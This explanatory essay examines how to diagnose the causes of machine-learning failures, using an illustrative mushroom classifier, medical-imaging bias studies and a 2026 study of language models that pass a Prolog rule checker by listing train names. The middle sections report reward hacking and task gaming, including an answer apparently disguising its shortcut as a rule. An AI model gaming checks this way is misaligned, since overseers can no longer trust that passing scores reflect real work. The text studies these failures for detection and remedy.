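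6. Cut the path from the model's output to its score, as the denoiser between CycleGAN's networks did. Exploitation by influence should then stop.

Labels can be wrong even if correcting them makes no measurable difference to a model's performance. In *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, Jones and Glocker (2025) marked 25% of the sick patients in one group, such as women or older people, as healthy in medical image datasets. For each of eleven combinations of dataset and group, they trained ten networks on these labels and ten on the clean ones, then tested them all on clean labels. The false labels did no statistically significant harm where a classifier trained to identify the group from the image had an AUC below 0.9. Where the group was easier to identify, its patients tended to get less accurate diagnoses.

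A network that can't distinguish the groups must make the same prediction for both when their scans look the same. Suppose the mislabelled group makes up 20% of patients, and a scan indicates a 60% chance of disease, but only 45% of such scans in that group are labelled "sick". If the network can identify the group, it predicts 45% for a patient in it and classifies the patient as healthy. Otherwise, it predicts 57%, the average over all patients, and classifies the patient as sick. The labels are equally wrong in both cases, but correcting them changes the diagnosis only if the network can identify the group.

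### One classifier, four possible causes

Suppose a network learns to classify mushrooms as edible or poisonous from labeled photographs on a hobbyists' website. Contributors often put a coin next to poisonous mushrooms to show their size. The network gets 72% on a field test. Experts checked the test's labels, and coins appear in it equally often with both kinds of mushroom. The accuracies below are invented for illustration, and each column assumes that the failure has only one cause.

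| Illustrative accuracy | Overfitting | Wrong labels | Informative artifact | Underspecification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training photographs | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Fresh photographs from the website | 73% | 93% | 93% | 98% |
| Field test | 72% | 72% | 72% | 72% |
| Field test, ten times the training data | 88% | 72% | 72% | 72% |
| Field test, corrected training labels | 72% | 91% | 72% | 72% |
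| Field test, coins balanced in training | 72% | 72% | 85% | 95% |
| Field test, range over ten seeds | 71–73% | 71–73% | 71–73% | 55–94% |

In the "wrong labels" column, contributors regularly mistake one poisonous species for an edible one. In the "informative artifact" column, many photographs are too unclear to identify the species, so the coin adds information. In the last column, either the mushroom or the coin alone is enough to determine the label.

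The table has no row for cutting the path to the score, because the network's answers don't affect its photographs or labels. Longer training could widen the gap between training and field accuracy in more than one column, so it would not identify the cause. Testing on fresh photographs from the website is more useful, because an overfitted network does badly on them while a network that uses the coins still does well.

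The last two columns differ most clearly in their response to new seeds, and even that difference may disappear. If this kind of network is strongly biased toward coins over gills, the networks trained from all ten seeds will learn to use the coin, and the range will be as narrow as for an informative artifact. The developer could then hide every coin, retrain, and compare the loss on fresh website photographs with the original loss. An equally low loss would mean that the coin had added no information to what the mushroom showed, so the data had not determined which of the two to use. A higher loss would suggest that the coin carried extra information, although the network might just be bad at learning from gills.

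Wrong labels can also look like an artifact. For example, the contributors who use coins may also be more cautious and label any doubtful mushroom "poisonous". Balancing the coins might then improve the field score even though the labels are at fault.

Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023), in *No Fair Lunch*, describe this problem in medical imaging. A patient's group can predict the label because the disease is more common in that group, because it looks different there, or because annotators apply different criteria. They argue that, for any training set, opposing causal explanations can fit the data equally well. In their examples, age predicts Alzheimer's disease because it is a real risk factor, while race predicts the result of a skin biopsy because some patients have less access to a clinic. Both patterns can look the same in the data, but a network should use the link with age and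 ignore the link with race. Deciding whether to use a link requires knowing how the data arose and how people will use the network.

### Listing the trains instead of finding the rule

A 2026 study of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) in language models uses one of these changes to detect a shortcut. In RLVR, a program checks a model's answers and issues the reward.

The tasks come from SLR-Bench, a test of logical reasoning that Helff, Omar and colleagues (2025) introduced in *SLR*. Each prompt describes several trains, with facts such as the colour and length of their cars, and states which trains are eastbound and which are westbound. The model has to write the shortest rule that separates the two groups, in the programming language Prolog. For example, a train might be eastbound if it has a red car. The benchmark's software generates each task from a hidden rule, at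 one of 20 levels of difficulty. The checker only runs the model's answer on the trains in the prompt and checks that it classifies them correctly. It doesn't compare the answer with the hidden rule, because the same rule can take many forms.

An answer can pass by listing the eastbound trains by name. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, detect this with isomorphic perturbation testing. They rename every train and car, leave properties such as colour unchanged, and run the model's original answer again. A rule about red cars still works, but a list that includes "train0" fails because no train has that name any more. Renaming breaks the correlation between a cue (the name) and the label, so they count an answer as a shortcut if it passes the original check but fails after the renaming.

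They gave each model 1,000 tasks, including 250 in the hardest tier. They did not know how OpenAI had trained its models, so those entries are assumptions.

| Model | Trained with RLVR? | Shortcuts in 1,000 tasks | Hardest tasks solved with a genuine rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Presumably | 4 | 50% |
| GPT-5 Mini, high reasoning effort | Presumably | 83 | 44% |
| GPT-5 Mini, medium effort | Presumably | 32 | 23% |
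| GPT-5 Mini, low effort | Presumably | 0 | 8% |
| GPT-5 Nano | Presumably | 368 | 3% |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | Yes | 13 | 2% |
| OLMo-3 32B | Yes | 0 | 2% |
| OLMo-3 7B | Yes | 0 | 0% |
| Ministral-3, three sizes | No | 0 | 2–7% |
| GPT-5 (chat) | Presumably not | 0 | 14% |
| GPT-4.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4 Turbo | Presumably not | 0 | 0–2% |

Of the 500 shortcuts, 459 came from the harder half of the levels. Some answers openly listed the trains. In one task, GPT-5 wrote something that looked like a rule, but its conditions only named particular cars. Helff and colleagues suggest that optimisation pressure may have favoured hiding the shortcut. However, the prompt asked for a rule with conditions, so a model could produce the same answer just by following the requested format.

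### Did the training or the task cause it?

Task difficulty alone doesn't explain the lists, because GPT-4o found a genuine rule for only 1% of the hardest tasks but never listed the trains.

The comparison between models is still weak evidence that RLVR is responsible. The models also differ in size, training data and how long they reason, and GPT-5 Nano produced 74% of the shortcuts. Two of the three models known to have had RLVR produced none. OLMo-3.1 had more RLVR than OLMo-3 32B and produced 13 shortcuts. This fits the prediction about optimisation pressure, but it comes from only one pair of models.

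AIML-TUDA's *Reward Hacking & SLR-Bench Leaderboard*, from the same research group, covers 56 combinations of model and reasoning effort. Thirty produced no shortcuts, including ones with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi-K2.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini. The five that produced the most all used small OpenAI reasoning models, so something specific to those models may contribute. The leaderboard doesn't list training methods. Its results also weaken the paper's claim that more reasoning leads to more shortcuts, since GPT-OSS 120B produced 4 at low effort, 57 at medium and 11 at high. On the page for its testing toolkit, *Isomorphic Perturbation Testing (IPT)*, the group attributes the lists only to "some LLMs". That wording fits this evidence better than the paper's broader statement about RLVR-trained models.

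A controlled experiment provides better evidence. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model on these tasks with RLVR, for about 500 steps each. The original checker rewarded one copy, and a checker that renamed the trains and cars rewarded the other. The first copy's scores on the two checks rose together until about step 250. Its score on the original check then kept rising while its score on the renamed check levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of 10. For the second copy, the gap stayed near zero.

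Both runs used the same tasks, starting model and training method, so the difference in checkers probably caused the gap. RLVR can therefore teach a model to write lists if the checker accepts them, but it doesn't do so with every checker. There was only one run with each checker, so the experiment doesn't show how much the result varies with the random seed. It also had no supervised comparison. Supervised training on the hidden rules would penalise lists, but supervised training on examples that contain lists would teach a model to write them, so RLVR may not be the only way to produce this behaviour.

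The experiment shows reward hacking in the copy trained with the original checker, because the researchers know what its reward was. The lists from GPT-5 Nano are evidence only of task gaming. Helff and colleagues acknowledge that renaming also does not show whether a model knows how the checker works.

Renaming also can't detect underspecification. If the only eastbound train has one red car and the only westbound train has one blue car, the rules "has a red car" and "has no blue car" both fit eastbound trains before and after the renaming. Telling them apart would require new trains, such as one with both a red car and a blue car.

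### Remedies that match the cause

More training tasks would not have fixed the problem with the original checker, because lists would have earned the reward on those tasks too. Changing the checker removed the incentive to write lists. More data is also a poor remedy for a persistent artifact. Geirhos and colleagues observe that opportunities for shortcuts remain even when datasets grow by orders of magnitude, because the systematic biases remain. This is a judgement about existing datasets rather than a controlled experiment, but it agrees with the hospital example, where more scans would not have helped.

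Remedies for artifacts change the data. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, describes masking the cue, painting over it with a generative model, and adding examples in which it no longer predicts the label. These changes can make a model worse on ordinary examples, as in *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025), where researchers fine-tuned two vision-language models on increasingly varied examples of misleading correlations. The models did get better at handling kinds of misleading correlations they had not seen in training.

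*Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) tested whether one remedy works for different causes of bias. Fair representation learning trains a network so that its features don't reveal a patient's group. The researchers biased medical datasets by removing some of one group's examples, altering its images or corrupting its labels, then tested the trained networks on unbiased data. Over 660 training runs, the method improved on ordinary training only when the bias was in the images and the group was easy to identify. When the group was hard to identify, the method made diagnoses substantially worse for both groups.

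They also prove that the method can't help if the test data come from the same distribution as the training data. Group information must help to predict the training labels, or the method removes nothing an ordinary network would have used. That information must also be useless on the test data, or removing it does harm. Both conditions can't hold for the same distribution.

The experiment supports matching the remedy to the cause, but it also shows how hard it is to predict from theory which remedy will suit which cause. In *No Fair Lunch*, Jones and colleagues had suggested that this kind of method might suit differences in how common a disease is. They doubted that anything except better data could generally correct unfair differences in how the disease looks. In the later experiment, though, the method worked best on differences in how the disease looks.

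Other remedies for shifted data also fail when they don't match the shift. Some methods make the network's features statistically similar for inputs from the old and new settings, but they may match backgrounds or colours instead of the objects. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) reports that many existing methods generalised poorly when the problem was a misleading correlation, and that some did worse than ordinary training. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared methods meant to cope with new kinds of data on seven datasets, and found that carefully implemented ordinary training did as well. A general claim of robustness is therefore a poor basis for choosing a method when the kind of shift is unknown.

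### Would a shifted test be enough?

Geirhos and colleagues want it to become standard practice to test models on data that differs systematically from the training data. A sceptic could conclude that the cause of a failure hardly matters, because such tests will catch every failure and developers can keep changing the model until it passes.

The sceptic is right that the mushroom network's 72% on the field test is reason enough not to release it, whatever the cause. But that score is the same in all four columns of the table, and most of the repairs help in only one of them, so the score alone isn't enough to choose a repair.

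Researchers who try repairs until the score on a shifted test improves are also optimizing for that test. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020) describes how this happened with VQA-CP, a test of questions about pictures. Its designers arranged the data so that the common answers to each type of question in training were rare in the test, and vice versa. They provided no validation set, so many researchers tuned their methods on the test. To demonstrate the problem, the paper used a method that ignored the pictures and picked answers at random, favouring those that had been rare in training. It scored 83.25% on yes-or-no questions, compared with 72.78% for the best published method in the paper's comparison. On yes-or-no questions held out from the training data, it scored 55.36%.

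A developer also has to know what to shift. Jones and colleagues point out that people rarely know all the biases in real data, and that anyone who had an unbiased dataset could train on it. New mushroom photographs won't reveal wrong labels if the same hobbyists label the new photographs. New aerial photographs would not have revealed CycleGAN's hidden message, because the networks reconstructed new photographs almost perfectly too.

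Sometimes the necessary data don't exist yet. A bank whose predictions influence defaults can't collect data on that influence before it uses the model. Similarly, the answers that will fool a reward model depend on the policy that later trains against it, so a test set assembled beforehand can include them only if someone guesses what that policy will find.
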